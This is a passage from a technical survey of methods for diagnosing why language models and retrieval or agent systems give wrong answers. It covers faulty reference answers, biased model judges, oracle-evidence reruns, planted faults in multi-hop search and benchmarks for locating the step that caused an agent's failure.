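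Retrieval can matter on this benchmark. When Ghawate gave the same model a search method that found less than 1% of the required records, the model scored 2% and declined to give a diagnosis in 428 of 439 cases. With the method used for the table, which found 78% of the required records, it scored 72%. However, this compares having almost no evidence with having most of it, so it doesn't show whether the records that were still missing caused the 95 failures.

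### Faulty references and grading

Some answers marked wrong are right. Of Jiao and colleagues' 3,131 traces of apparent failures, 376 (about 12%) were format errors, in which the answer was right but in another form, such as "27 years old" where the reference was "27". Some of Longpre and colleagues' "other" answers were also right answers in another form. Leung and colleagues checked 406 answers that GPT-4o had marked wrong and found that 29 were not errors.

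Partly right answers are harder to handle. One of Leung and colleagues' questions asks which of two companies reduced its liabilities more. The system named the right company but gave the reduction as $50 million instead of $30 million, because it had added two numbers. A grader that checked only the company's name would mark the answer correct, and the analysis would miss the numerical error.

A reference answer can also be too narrow. Another question is why the Philippines is prone to typhoons, and the reference answer is that it faces the part of the Pacific where 60% of typhoons form. The system's answer was the country's location, climate and topography. Leung and colleagues count this as an error and trace it to a passage that referred to "the country" without naming it. The search may have missed the passage for this reason, but the system's answer is vague rather than clearly false.

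If the reference is wrong, sorting by evidence can count a successful search as a failure. Jiao and colleagues instruct their judge to treat the reference as correct. When a search finds good evidence for the true answer, that evidence will not support a false reference, so a judge that follows the instructions should conclude that the evidence was insufficient. The case then counts as a retriever error or a search error.

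Faulty references matter more as models improve. Suppose 3% of the reference answers are wrong. Right answers marked wrong would then make up about 8% of the apparent failures for a model that is right 75% of the time, and about half for a model that is right 97% of the time. An evaluator should therefore check the references behind a strong model's apparent failures before looking for their causes in the model.

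### Judges that reject a false reference

Model judges create a problem for experiments with planted answers, because some of the answers they have to recognise are deliberately false. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced reference answers with wrong ones and asked 13 judges to decide whether answers were correct according to those references. In one example, they changed the reference to "Lando Norris", and the judge rejected an answer that named him.

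For each question, the judge was given two answers. It should have accepted the one that matched the false reference and rejected the one that gave the original, true answer. When the false references were drawn at random from other questions with the same type of answer, GPT-4o's accuracy on science questions fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. A judge that rejected every answer would have scored 50%. Across the judges, accuracy fell especially far on answers that matched the false reference.

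Qwen-2.5-72B, an open model, scored only 35.1% on the same test. Even if it rejected every answer that matched the false reference, it must have accepted the true answer at least 29% of the time. So it sometimes graded answers by its own knowledge instead of the reference.

More plausible false references lowered accuracy less, by at most 22 points for GPT-4o. GPT-5's accuracy never fell by more than 2.8 points in either version, so the problem may be small for the strongest judges, but many evaluations use cheaper ones.

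Lee and colleagues attribute the failures to stored knowledge. When they tested wrong references that matched the judge's own beliefs, the drop in accuracy almost disappeared, so it is unlikely that the judges had simply misunderstood the task. Firmer instructions to follow the reference reduced GPT-4o's drop on the science questions from 48.7 to 34.1 points. Asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 66.2 points, although it helped when the false references were plausible.

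In an experiment like the one in which the US declares war on Taiwan, such a judge might reject "Taiwan" and accept "Germany", which would reverse the result. The same bias would affect any alternative expected answer that contradicts a well-known fact. Missed matches lower the match sensitivity and move answers into the unmatched remainder. If 60 of 100 failures matched the alternative answer and the judge missed 40% of those matches, the evaluator would count only 36. The losses would also be uneven, because Lee and colleagues found larger drops for stable facts than for fast-changing ones, which a model is less likely to have learned well.

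For names, numbers and dates, a program that compares text avoids this problem if it allows for different forms of the same answer. For longer answers, a judge could pick out the final answer without seeing any reference, and a program could then compare it with the references. If a judge has to do the matching itself, the evaluator should test it on answers known to match false references. Testing it only with true references would not be enough, because GPT-4o looked almost perfect on those.

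### Reading the model's reasoning

A trace can show why a model answered wrongly when the answer and the retrieved evidence don't. For example, when Claude Opus 4.8 lost track of an item in a software-release log, its written reasoning showed that it had found the right line but misapplied it. A search for the wrong person looks the same whether the model misread a document or guessed without evidence, but the reasoning before the search may show which happened.

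But a false step in the reasoning may not be what made the answer wrong. In *GRACE*, a study of whether individual reasoning steps are faithful, 49.5% of traces with an unfaithful step still ended in the correct answer. A model may correct a mistake later or never use the false statement. To find out how many failures such steps cause, an evaluator also needs to know how often traces without them fail, as with the missing records in FinRCA-Bench.

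Schemes that label the first false step can pick out a mistake that didn't affect the answer. Suppose a model is working on the two sales reports and writes that report A covers March, when it actually covers April. It then takes the right figures from report A, forgets the fee and answers 1,200. The first-error label would go to the wrong month, which has no effect on the calculation. In this case, comparing answers identifies the mistake that mattered, because 1,200 matches the alternative answer for a forgotten fee.

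Even when the first false step affects the answer, a later one may affect it too. A model that uses report B and then forgets the fee will answer 750. The first-error label would be "wrong report", but if the evaluator corrected only that step and the model still forgot the fee, it would answer 1,200. The evaluator can find both mistakes by reading the trace, but has to correct a step and let the model continue to find out whether correcting that step alone would have been enough.

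## Supplying the right evidence and asking again

An evaluator can also test whether missing evidence caused a failure by giving the model oracle evidence, meaning the correct supporting material, and repeating the question without changing anything else. In the earlier case of the two defendants, the model answered "Torres" without having seen the passage about Price's eight-year sentence. If it answers "Price" once it has both passages, the missing passage probably caused the error. If it still answers "Torres", it has another problem, perhaps in addition to the missing passage.

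### Subtracting one score from the other

Evaluators often run this test on a whole benchmark and compare two scores. If A is ordinary accuracy and A_o is accuracy with oracle evidence, then

retrieval loss = A_o − A

reasoning loss = 1 − A_o

The two losses add up to 1 − A, the share of questions that the model originally got wrong.

*BrowseComp-Plus* (2025), a benchmark of hard search questions, gives the most convincing example of this method. GPT-4.1 answered 14.58% of the questions correctly when it used keyword search and 93.49% when it received all the relevant documents. The retrieval loss is therefore 78.9 points, and the reasoning loss is 6.5. Annotators checked the remaining failures and confirmed that the documents contained enough to answer those questions.

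The errors that remain are not always reasoning errors, though. Qwen3-32B scored 83.25% on the same test, but for 50 questions (about 6%) the documents were too long for the model's context window. Those questions account for more than a third of the loss attributed to reasoning. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) examined 2,588 failures by four small models that had been given the right passage. Software classed at least 61% of each model's failures as text with no meaningful overlap with the passage. Another 24% of the largest model's failures were refusals, and neither kind of failure looks much like a wrong inference from the right information.

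The subtraction also assumes that retrieval and reasoning do not interact, so that supplying the evidence changes only whether the model has it, not how well the model reasons. In practice, supplying the evidence usually changes other things too, such as the length of the prompt. In *Benchmarking Deep Search over Heterogeneous Enterprise Data* (2025), the oracle evidence amounted to 0.213% of the original data. No model reached perfect accuracy even with this evidence, and any improvement over reading all the data could come from the shorter prompt as well as from the evidence.

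The interaction is easiest to see when a model searches several times. *CoSearch* (2026) measures how much harm poor retrieval does by moving documents that contain the right answer to the top of each results list while the model is still working. The model reads them before it writes its next query, so better retrieval at one step changes both the reasoning and the searches that follow. For the same reason, repairing one step and keeping the rest can give a different diagnosis from regenerating everything after that step, as *When Failures Propagate* (2026) found.

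The form of the evidence matters too. *ENTLORE* (2026), a benchmark of questions about organisations, has four oracle versions, which range from selected paragraphs to a list of documents that the model must open page by page. A model that stops before the last page would fail the final version but might pass the first. *DocScope* (2026) uses such differences by supplying the right pages of a long document, then the locations of the relevant regions, and then the facts in those regions. Extracting the facts was the largest difficulty. Supplying evidence in stages is more informative than a single subtraction, although a model given the extracted facts has little of the original task left to do.

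### Four versions of each question

*Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* (2026) introduced DeR2, a benchmark that asks each question under four conditions. Doctoral students wrote the questions from recent theoretical papers and listed the concepts, such as theorems and formulas, that a solver would need. These are the results in per cent for all 14 models and for two of them:

| Condition | Supplied with the question | Average | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
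|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | Nothing | 55.9 | 65.8 | 64.2 |
| Concepts only | The list of concepts | 75.4 | 83.8 | 80.9 |
| Related documents only | Papers that contain the concepts | 62.9 | 71.4 | 68.3 |
| Full set | Those papers and others on similar topics | 51.2 | 71.1 | 53.7 |

The retrieval loss depends heavily on which condition counts as the oracle. If the full set represents ordinary use, GPT-5.2 has a retrieval loss of 12.7 points and a reasoning loss of 16.2 when the concept list is the oracle, but losses of 0.3 and 28.6 when the related documents are the oracle. The paper uses "retrieval loss" for both the gap between the concepts and the related documents (12.5 points on average) and the gap between the concepts and the full set (24.2).

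With the full set, 12 of the 14 models also did worse than with no documents, which the subtraction does not allow for. The related documents alone helped every model. The paper attributes the drop to a failure of "mode switching", in which a model that could have solved the problem from stored knowledge drops that approach when it sees documents but doesn't manage to build a new argument from them. If so, adding documents changes how the model reasons, not just what it knows.

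The drop is clearer than its cause, partly because the prompts differed between conditions. With documents, the model had to open files one at a time and was instructed not to guess, while without them it only had to solve the problem. The software also cut the middle out of long texts, by default shortening them to 30,000 characters, which could have removed the passage the model needed. When a model judge labelled samples of 50 wrong answers from each of five models, the results were almost the same with no documents as with the full set. On average, 39.4 answers per sample lacked a core concept with no documents and 40.2 with the full set, while 38.8 and 40.2 contained a reasoning error. These labels are coarse enough to miss a change in reasoning, but they provide little evidence of one.

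Stored knowledge also makes the results harder to interpret. The question writers kept only questions that a test model, such as DeepSeek-R1, had got wrong three times without the concepts, yet the 14 models still averaged 55.9% without the concepts. The screening evidently left in questions that these models could work out or guess, so a correct answer in the document conditions doesn't show that the model used the documents.

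### When searching beats ideal evidence

Models can answer more accurately when they search for evidence themselves than when they are given oracle evidence, the paragraphs from which the questions were written. Accuracy with oracle evidence is therefore not always an upper limit. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 1,186 chemistry questions that need between one and four hops. Average accuracy was 37.2% with no documents, 69.1% with oracle evidence, and 80.9% when the models searched for themselves in up to five rounds.

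All 11 models did better with search than with the ideal paragraphs. GPT-4o scored 56.3% with the ideal paragraphs and 82.0% with search, so the subtraction would give it a retrieval loss of minus 25.6 points, which can't be a share of failures because it is negative.

Most of that advantage came from being able to reason before answering. With the ideal paragraphs, GPT-4o wrote an average of 10 tokens, little more than the answer itself. When it searched, it wrote about 449, including a partial answer after each round. Astaraki and colleagues gave it the same paragraphs again and told it to reason step by step, and it scored 78.1%, which cut the gap to 3.9 points. With the same change, the gap for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was about three points, with or without extended thinking.

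Astaraki and colleagues attribute the remaining advantage to taking in the evidence in stages. That is plausible, but the ideal paragraphs were short (about 750 tokens for a four-hop question), so they are unlikely to have been too much for the models to process at once. The searches may also have returned useful background that the ideal paragraphs lacked.

The difference between two scores can also hide gains and losses that offset each other. Mistral Large scored only 2.7 points higher when it could search than when it was given the ideal paragraphs. It answered 13.8% of the questions correctly only when it could search, and about 11% only with the ideal paragraphs.

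### When a longer prompt does the damage

Oracle evidence usually shortens the prompt, which can help even a model that had no trouble finding the evidence. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) inserted filler between the information and the question in short problems. To check that the models could still find the original problem, they asked them to recite it word for word. At 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems perfectly, about as many as without the filler, but its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%.

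In one example, the problem states that x1 = 100, x2 = x1 and x3 = x2 + 46. Without filler, the model correctly answered 146. With 25,000 blank spaces as filler, it worked out that x2 was 100, but three steps later it wrote that it did not have the value of x2 and concluded that the problem had no answer. The model had found the information, so this was not a selection failure in the usual sense.

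The first filler consisted of essays, which might have distracted the models. Du and colleagues replaced them with spaces and still saw large drops. They then blocked the model from attending to the filler, leaving only the greater distance between the information and the question. Llama's accuracy at adding three numbers from a list still fell from 97% to 47%. Accuracy also fell when the spaces came before the information and the question followed it directly, so distance doesn't explain the whole effect.

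Another test resembles a rerun with oracle evidence. Mistral-7B scored 35.5% on school math problems with about 26,000 tokens of essays in the prompt. When it first recited the problem and then solved it in a new, short prompt, it scored 66.7%. The evaluator had supplied no new information, yet subtracting the first score from the second would count the 31-point difference as retrieval loss.

The effect was smaller and less regular in the larger models, all of which are now old. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o lost seven points on the mathematics problems and none on the additions, while Gemini 2.0 gained six points on the mathematics problems. The figures for Claude are hard to use because two tasks have identical results at every length, which suggests a copying error. The models also recited and solved the problems in separate runs, so a model that could recite a problem may still have misread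 it while solving it.

### When the wrong items stay in view

Distractors can also do harm after a model has selected the right item. Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Back to the Question* by adding up to five irrelevant images to 9,052 multiple-choice questions about single images. Five extra images lowered accuracy by an average of 13.3 points across three open models with seven or eight billion parameters.

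One of the models, Qwen2.5-VL, usually picked the relevant image, and did so 99.4% of the time on questions about the sizes of objects. Its accuracy on those questions still fell from 87.7% to 67.7%. Telling it which image to use raised accuracy to 79.3%, which left a loss of 8.4 points even though the model no longer had to select the image itself.

On average across the five sets of questions, naming the right image recovered only 2.3 of the 13.1 points of accuracy that Qwen2.5-VL had lost, or 18%. It raised accuracy by more than 11 points on two sets but lowered it by about four on the other three. The prompt that named the image also had stricter instructions about the answer format, which may have lowered accuracy. Testing the new wording with a single image would show their effect.

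When the model had picked the right image and Huynh and colleagues removed the others, accuracy returned to its original level. This is not very surprising, since removing the other images recreates the original prompt. But naming the right image did not have the same effect. An evaluator who supplies only the right item is therefore testing two changes at once, because the model no longer has to choose and the other items can no longer interfere.

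Another model, LLaVA-OneVision, mainly had trouble selecting the right image. With five irrelevant images alongside the relevant one, it picked the relevant one only 26% to 34% of the time, compared with 17% by chance. Removing the images it had not picked made its results worse, because this usually removed the image it needed.

To find out how much of the loss in accuracy came from length, Huynh and colleagues replaced the irrelevant images with black ones of the same size. Accuracy then fell by 3.2 points instead of 13.3, so roughly three-quarters of the loss came from what the images showed. Content seems to matter in text as well. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on questions that required several documents. It scored 87.3% with no distractors, 85.0% with random documents added and 37.4% with passages written to look relevant.

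### Would the answer have changed anyway?

A model can give a different answer the second time even if nothing has changed. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly. It will get about 40 wrong. If the evaluator asks those 40 again without changing anything, it will get about 24 right. An evaluator who had added oracle evidence before asking again might credit the evidence with all 24 corrections.

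The remedy is to rerun the failed questions with the original prompt as a control. If 60 of 100 failures disappear with oracle evidence and 25 disappear in the control, the evidence accounts for a net 35. To tell which failures the evidence fixed, the evaluator needs several attempts at each question in both conditions. Testing the new evidence on questions the model originally got right is also useful, because it may cause the model to get some of them wrong.

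Irrelevant changes to a prompt can alter answers too. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) tested eight models on questions from four benchmarks, asking each question 20 times on its own and 20 times after 10,000 tokens of made-up words. On one benchmark, MMLU-Pro, the made-up words lowered GPT-5.4's overall accuracy by only 2.1 points. But its accuracy on individual questions rose or fell by an average of 6.7 points, and most of these changes cancelled out.

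To estimate how much of this was chance, Zhang and colleagues repeatedly sampled the runs without added text and compared the samples. Chance produced an average movement of 2.1 points, so the made-up words accounted for the other 4.6. For another model, gpt-oss-120b, on difficult science questions, the observed movement was 6.6 points, of which chance accounted for 5.3. Without this comparison, the two models would have looked equally sensitive to irrelevant text. With one attempt per question instead of 20, chance would have a much larger effect.

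Accuracy changed far more on some questions than on average. On the tenth of MMLU-Pro questions where GPT-5.4's accuracy fell most, the drop was 36.8 points, of which chance explained 10.6. These results come from a version that answered without reasoning first, and even a low level of reasoning sharply reduced the effect. The questions most affected also differed between models, so an evaluator can't use one model to find the fragile questions and then exclude them when testing another.

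Chance may also affect some of the chemistry results. When models searched, they wrongly answered an average of 6.7% of the questions they had answered correctly from memory. Astaraki and colleagues describe this as retrieval suppressing stored knowledge, but some of those answers might also have changed if the models had answered from memory again.

Rerunning the same prompt controls for chance but not for the effects of altering the prompt. The evaluator therefore also needs a control that alters the prompt without supplying the missing evidence. If the test adds a passage, the control can add an irrelevant passage of the same length. If the test removes distractors, the control can replace them with neutral text, much as Huynh and colleagues used black images.

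### When a rerun and a match disagree

A rerun tests whether the evidence made a difference, while a match suggests which wrong item the model used or which step it got wrong. The two can lead to conflicting conclusions. Suppose a long prompt contains both sales reports from the earlier example, and the evaluator then repeats the question with report A alone. The reference answer is 1,080.

| First answer | What it matches | Answer with report A alone | Label from the rerun |
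|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | Report B used, fee left out | 1,200 | Reasoning loss |
| 1,200 | Report A used, fee left out | 1,080 | Retrieval loss |

In the first case, the rerun corrects which report the model uses, but the model still leaves out the fee. The subtraction therefore counts the whole failure as a reasoning error, and the change in the answer from 750 to 1,200 is the only sign that the model used report B.

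In the second case, the model apparently used the right report from the start but left out the fee. Supplying report A alone still fixed the answer, perhaps because the prompt was shorter or because report B no longer interfered. Calling this "retrieval loss" would be misleading, since the model already had the right figures. But an evaluator who relied only on the match might try to improve the model's arithmetic, when shortening the prompt would have been enough. If rerunning the original prompt unchanged also fixes the answer, neither diagnosis is reliable.

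The two methods work better together. *RAG-Stress* (2026) asks a model each question without documents, with a clean document, and with a document in which one edited statement supports a chosen wrong answer. It then counts how often the model adopts that wrong answer on questions it answered correctly without documents. In one example, the reference answer is "Tomb Raider" and the edited document supports "Uncharted". Under strict instructions to follow the document, the model answered "Tomb Raider" with the clean document and "Uncharted" with the edited one. The correct answer with the clean document makes it unlikely that the instructions or the presence of a document caused the error, and the match between the wrong answer and the edited statement links the error to that statement. Under looser instructions, the model answered "Tomb Raider" with both documents.

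## Planting a fault in a multi-step search

When a model searches only once, an evaluator can supply the right passage and see whether the answer changes. The cause of a wrong answer is harder to find when the model searches several times, because each search depends on what the model found before. One question in *When Failures Propagate* asks who is president of the new country that set up a Commission on Truth and Friendship with Satyo Husodo's birth country. The model needs three hops to find that Husodo was born in Indonesia, then that Indonesia set up the commission with East Timor, and then that East Timor's president is Francisco Guterres, the reference answer.

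An early error can make a later search look faulty. Suppose the first search wrongly points to Malaysia. The model will then look for a commission that Malaysia set up, and probably find nothing. Someone reading the trace might blame the search engine for the empty second search, although the real problem was the query. A later search can also make the early error harmless. For example, the model might search for the commission by name, learn that Indonesia and East Timor set it up, and answer correctly.

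A finished trace often doesn't show which error caused the wrong answer. In *When Failures Propagate*, Pothuru, Setty and Vidra therefore planted faults at hops they chose, so they could score diagnostic methods against a known cause.

### Seven faults and a live rerun

Pothuru and colleagues damaged one hop at a time in searches by Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini. They could remove the search results, replace them with irrelevant documents, or swap the query for one on a different subject. They could also add outdated evidence or a false claim stated confidently, change one fact in an otherwise relevant document, or force the model to answer before its next search.

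After most of these faults, the model continued live from the next hop, writing new queries, receiving new results and choosing when to answer. Editing a saved trace would have kept the old searches, which don't reflect how the model reacts to the fault. The document collection stayed correct, so a later search could still return the true fact.

In the main experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 received empty, irrelevant, false or outdated evidence at one hop of a three-hop question that it had previously answered correctly. Only 100 of the 584 runs ended in a wrong answer. On HotpotQA, another collection of multi-hop questions, only 11 of 376 did. Because most runs with faults like these did not end in a wrong answer, an engineer who finds an empty search result in a failed trace can't assume that it caused the failure.

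A run can reach a correct answer despite a fault for different reasons. *SSCBench* (2026), a study of fault-injection tests, notes that two runs can have the same planted fault and the same outcome even if later steps revealed the correct information in only one of them. The model may also answer from stored knowledge. *From Logs to Faults* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2026) describes a company chatbot that gave the correct full name for "GDPR" although its search missed the section that defines the term. The paper found at least one faulty stage in 37% of 1,500 ordinary runs of five document-based systems, and more than a third of those faulty runs still gave a correct answer.

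### How often a planted fact appears in the answer

The altered facts are the most useful faults for testing the comparison of answers, because the evaluator knows the false value and can look for it. If a hop's documents contained the final answer, the software altered that. Otherwise it altered a name that the model had carried into a later search, such as "East Timor", or failing that, another prominent name or number. Pothuru and colleagues then sorted the results into three outcomes, which they call resisted (a correct answer), absorbed (a wrong answer that contains the planted value) and derailed (any other failure):

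| Altered hop | Runs | Correct | Planted value in answer | Other failure | Share of failures with planted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 311 | 220 | 32 | 59 | 35% |
| 2 | 168 | 117 | 20 | 31 | 39% |
| 3 | 48 | 13 | 8 | 27 | 23% |
| All | 527 | 350 | 60 | 117 | 34% |

Only 60 of the 177 wrong answers (34%) contained the planted value. An evaluator who searched the wrong answers for that value would miss the other two-thirds, even though all 177 runs contained a false fact. Checking the model's later queries would help even less, since only 19 of the 301 runs with a later query used the planted value in one.

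The 34% measures match sensitivity, and it is far below the 90% in the earlier worked examples. An evaluator who assumed 90% sensitivity and no false matches would use the correction formula and attribute about 38% of these failures to the planted fact, though it may have caused nearly all of them.

The planted fault probably didn't cause every failure, though. The models ran at their providers' default settings, so answers could vary from run to run, and the study had no control in which a run resumed without a fault. If 10% of the 527 runs would have failed anyway, that would account for about 53 failures. The planted value would then appear in 60 of the other 124, or 48%. Pothuru and colleagues acknowledge that they need this control and leave it to later work.

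The figure also depends on what counts as a match. In the East Timor question, the software replaced "East Timor" with "Chris Harrison" at hop 2. The model continued for three more rounds and then replied that the president's name was not provided. This counted as "derailed" because the reply did not contain "Chris Harrison". But when the altered fact is an intermediate one, the alternative expected answer should be the answer that the planted value implies, not the planted value. If the software had planted "the Philippines", the alternative would have been the name of the Philippine president, and a reply giving that name would also have counted as "derailed". "Chris Harrison" is not a country, so it doesn't imply any answer, and it was fairly sensible for the model to say that the name was missing.

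Pothuru and colleagues did not work out the implied answers, but their totals limit how much difference this could make. Altered names that the model had carried forward led to 34 of the failures, and the answers in seven of these failures contained the planted name. Even if the other 27 answers all matched the implied answer, the overall share would rise only from 34% to 49%.

The test is fairer when the planted fact is the final answer itself, because the planted value is then the right alternative. These 346 runs produced 53 of the 60 matches. The number of failures among them isn't reported, but the other totals imply it was between 69 and 143. Match sensitivity for these faults was therefore between 37% and 77%, so at least 23% of the failures didn't match even in this simple case.

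### Finding the damaged hop

Pothuru and colleagues mainly compared four ways of finding the hop they had damaged:

- A coverage method, which they adapted from Doctor-RAG, looks for the words of the reference answer in each hop's documents. It names the earliest hop with too few of them.
- A model judge reads the trace and names the earliest hop where the model went wrong.
- A repair test with later hops kept repeats one hop's original search in the clean document collection, leaves the other hops as they were, and makes the model answer again.
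- A repair test with later hops redone makes the same repair but lets the model continue searching from there.

Both repair tests start with the earliest hop and name the first one whose repair produces the right answer. The main experiment, with its 100 failures, did not include the test with later hops redone. These are the shares of failures for which each method named the right hop:

| Method | Fault at hop 1 (43 failures) | Fault at hop 2 (36) | Fault at hop 3 (21) | All (100) |
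|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 91% | 0% | 0% | 39% |
| Model judge | 26% | 25% | 43% | 29% |
| Repair, later hops kept | 51% | 25% | 48% | 41% |
| Always naming hop 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 43% |

The coverage method's 91% at hop 1 is little evidence that it can locate faults, because it named hop 1 in 96 of the 100 failures. Naming hop 1 every time would have been right more often than any of the three methods. The method favours hop 1 because the document found there often lacks the words of the final answer even when the search works. In the East Timor question, for example, a document about Husodo's birth country would not be expected to mention Francisco Guterres.

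The judge had a milder bias. It named hop 3 in about a third of the failures when the fault was at hop 1 or hop 2, so its 43% at hop 3 is less informative than it seems. With altered facts, its choices did depend on where the fault was. It named hop 2 in 49% of failures when the fault was there, compared with 20% when the fault was at hop 1 and 3% when it was at hop 3.

### Two repairs that ask different questions

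Keeping the later hops tests whether better documents at one hop would have been enough by themselves. Redoing the later hops tests whether the model would have succeeded if it had continued from the repaired hop. The two tests can give different results, and either can lead us to blame the wrong hop.

Suppose a fault at hop 1 makes the model search for a Malaysian commission. If the evaluator repairs hop 1 but keeps the later hops' results, the model still has their documents about Malaysia. Its answer may stay wrong, and the evaluator could then wrongly rule out hop 1 as the cause. Redoing the later searches avoids this error.

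But redoing the later searches can lead the test to the wrong hop when the fault is at hop 2. The test first repairs hop 1, where nothing is wrong, and lets the model continue. The model then searches again at hop 2 and gets clean documents, which removes the planted fault. If the answer is now right, the test wrongly attributes the error to hop 1.

The results for altered facts fit this explanation:

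| Method | Fault at hop 1 (91 failures) | Fault at hop 2 (51) | Both (142) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 100% | 0% | 64% |
| Model judge | 43% | 49% | 45% |
| Repair, later hops kept | 88% | 59% | 77% |
| Repair, later hops redone | 92% | 14% | 64% |
| Always naming hop 1 | 100% | 0% | 64% |

Redoing the later hops identified the right hop in 91 of the 142 failures, the same number as always naming hop 1. Keeping the later hops unchanged identified it in 110, and was the only method that did better than always naming hop 1. In the 51 failures where the fault was at hop 2, this method was right in 30 and the judge in 25, a difference that could easily be chance.

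The methods also gave different results for the East Timor failure. Coverage and the repair test that redid the later hops both selected hop 1, and the judge selected hop 3. Only the repair test that kept the later hops selected hop 2, where the fault was.

Each repair test was limited to two repairs per failure and started with the earliest hops, so neither could find an altered fact at hop 3. The 35 failures with a fact altered at hop 3 therefore can't be used to measure how well repair works there. The judge had no such limit and named the right hop in 20 of them.

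All four methods also received the reference answer, which nobody has when a system answers users' questions. Some groups are small. In the main experiment, for example, the judge's 43% at hop 3 has a 95% interval from 19% to 71%. The questions that still failed after a fault also differed from hop to hop. The hop-1 failures came from 22 questions and the hop-3 failures from 10, with only four in common, so a difference between columns may come from the questions rather than from the position of the fault.

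### Failures that people have labelled

Other researchers collect natural failures and ask people which step caused them. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, assembled 184 failures from 127 systems in which several AI agents work together. Three experts looked for the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. This took them about 84 hours in total, and they were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels.

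Three methods used a language model to find the labelled step. The best was right 14.2% of the time on average, only slightly better than the 11.6% expected from picking steps at random (about 19% on the shorter logs and 4% on the longer ones).

*RAFFLES* (Zhu, Hong and colleagues, 2025) did much better on the same logs. A model judge proposes a step and gives reasons why it was a mistake, why it was the earliest serious one, and why correcting it would have made the run succeed. Other model calls score each reason, and the judge can then choose a different step. With Claude Sonnet 4, this method found the exact step in 51.6% of 126 logs that averaged nine steps, and in 27.6% of 58 logs that averaged 51 steps. FAMAS, which reruns the tasks, did worse on the short logs (23.8%) but better on the long ones (41.4%).

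Counting near misses makes accuracy look much higher, which can be misleading. With Llama 3.3 70B, Zhu and colleagues' method came within five steps of the label in 92.9% of the short logs. A single prompt to the same model did so in 90.5%, because a window of five steps in each direction covers most of a nine-step log.

Newer judges still do poorly on long runs. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) had people mark the first mistake in runs by software and computer-use agents, and tested six judges, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, on finding it. The best results were 26.8% on software tasks and 32.3% on computer use. Human annotators agreed fairly well on the location (a kappa of 0.73, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so unclear labels probably explain only part of the difficulty.

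As with false steps in written reasoning, the first mistake isn't necessarily the cause of a failure. Rahman and colleagues found that agents still solved the task in 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake. Likewise, an evaluator who plants a false fact knows where the fault is but needs a control run to find out whether it changed the outcome. A label for the decisive step does identify a cause, but it relies on someone's judgement about what would have happened if that step had been different.

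People can reasonably disagree about that. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts marked every step they thought contributed to a failure in 289 runs. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by only one. In one example, the experts disagreed about whether the agents should have searched the web first or started by writing code. They had to decide for themselves what a good run would look like, which may explain why they agreed less than annotators who only had to find the first mistake.

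Researchers also define the faulty step differently. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) defines it as the earliest step after which every possible continuation fails. In the East Timor run, the planted fault was at hop 2, but the model could still have found the true fact in the clean document collection. Failure became inevitable only later, perhaps when the model stopped searching. The judge chose hop 3, which was the wrong location for the planted fault but might be right under this definition.

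### Checking a diagnosis by replay

The way failures are labelled can also make a fixed guess score well, as with always naming hop 1. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that always naming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time in their tests. They replayed 596 failures by agents that handled airline and retail customers, and in only 66 could they confirm a step that had put the goal out of reach. In most of the others, the agent had stopped too early. By convention, those failures are labelled at the point where the agent gave up, which is usually near the end. On failures with a confirmed step, always naming the last step was little better than chance.

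*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) avoids labels by testing whether a diagnosis leads to a successful repair. A model reads a failed run, chooses one step and proposes a replacement action. The software restores the situation just before that step, makes the replacement and lets the original agent continue in five separate runs. It also runs five controls that repeat the agent's original action at the same step, and subtracts their success rate from that of the repaired runs. Pothuru and colleagues lacked this kind of control, although this one measures how often runs succeed on their own rather than how often they fail on their own.

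The control mattered, because when Canale and Soulis restarted 62 failed runs at random steps without changing anything, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. Restarting at a well-chosen step with a correction from Grok 4.7, which had the highest score of 13 models, succeeded 55.8% of the time, compared with about 4.5% for unchanged restarts at the same steps. In one run, a correction from Gemini 3.8 Flash apparently made things worse, failing all five times while the original action succeeded in three of the five controls.

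Scoring the models by agreement with each other, rather than by successful repairs, would have changed which one looked best at diagnosis. GPT-6 Astra chose the most popular step more often than any other model but came eighth for successful repairs. The differences between the 13 models were too small to establish a reliable order, so this is weak evidence about GPT-6 Astra itself. A successful repair doesn't prove that the chosen step was the original cause, since an action later in the run may compensate for an earlier mistake.

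### How planted faults differ from natural ones

A planted fault has a known location, but planting it can leave clues that a natural fault would not. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) examined 311 runs into which other researchers had inserted an error. In 310 of them, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the error because of how the software resumed the run. Anyone who noticed this could find the error by looking for the last step with reasoning. Small models trained on the labels scored almost 100%, but lost 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added task-related reasoning after the error.

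Another benchmark contains 108 planted and 55 natural failures. A simple classifier that read the words of one step at a time found 65.7% of the planted errors but only 20.0% of the natural ones. GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of the planted errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. Both scored 50.3% overall, so the overall score doesn't reflect this large difference. The type of task may explain some of it, because all of the coding failures were planted and most of the natural failures came from other agent tasks. On those other tasks, the gap between the classifier's scores on planted and natural errors shrank from 45.7 points to 12.5, and the smaller gap could be due to chance.

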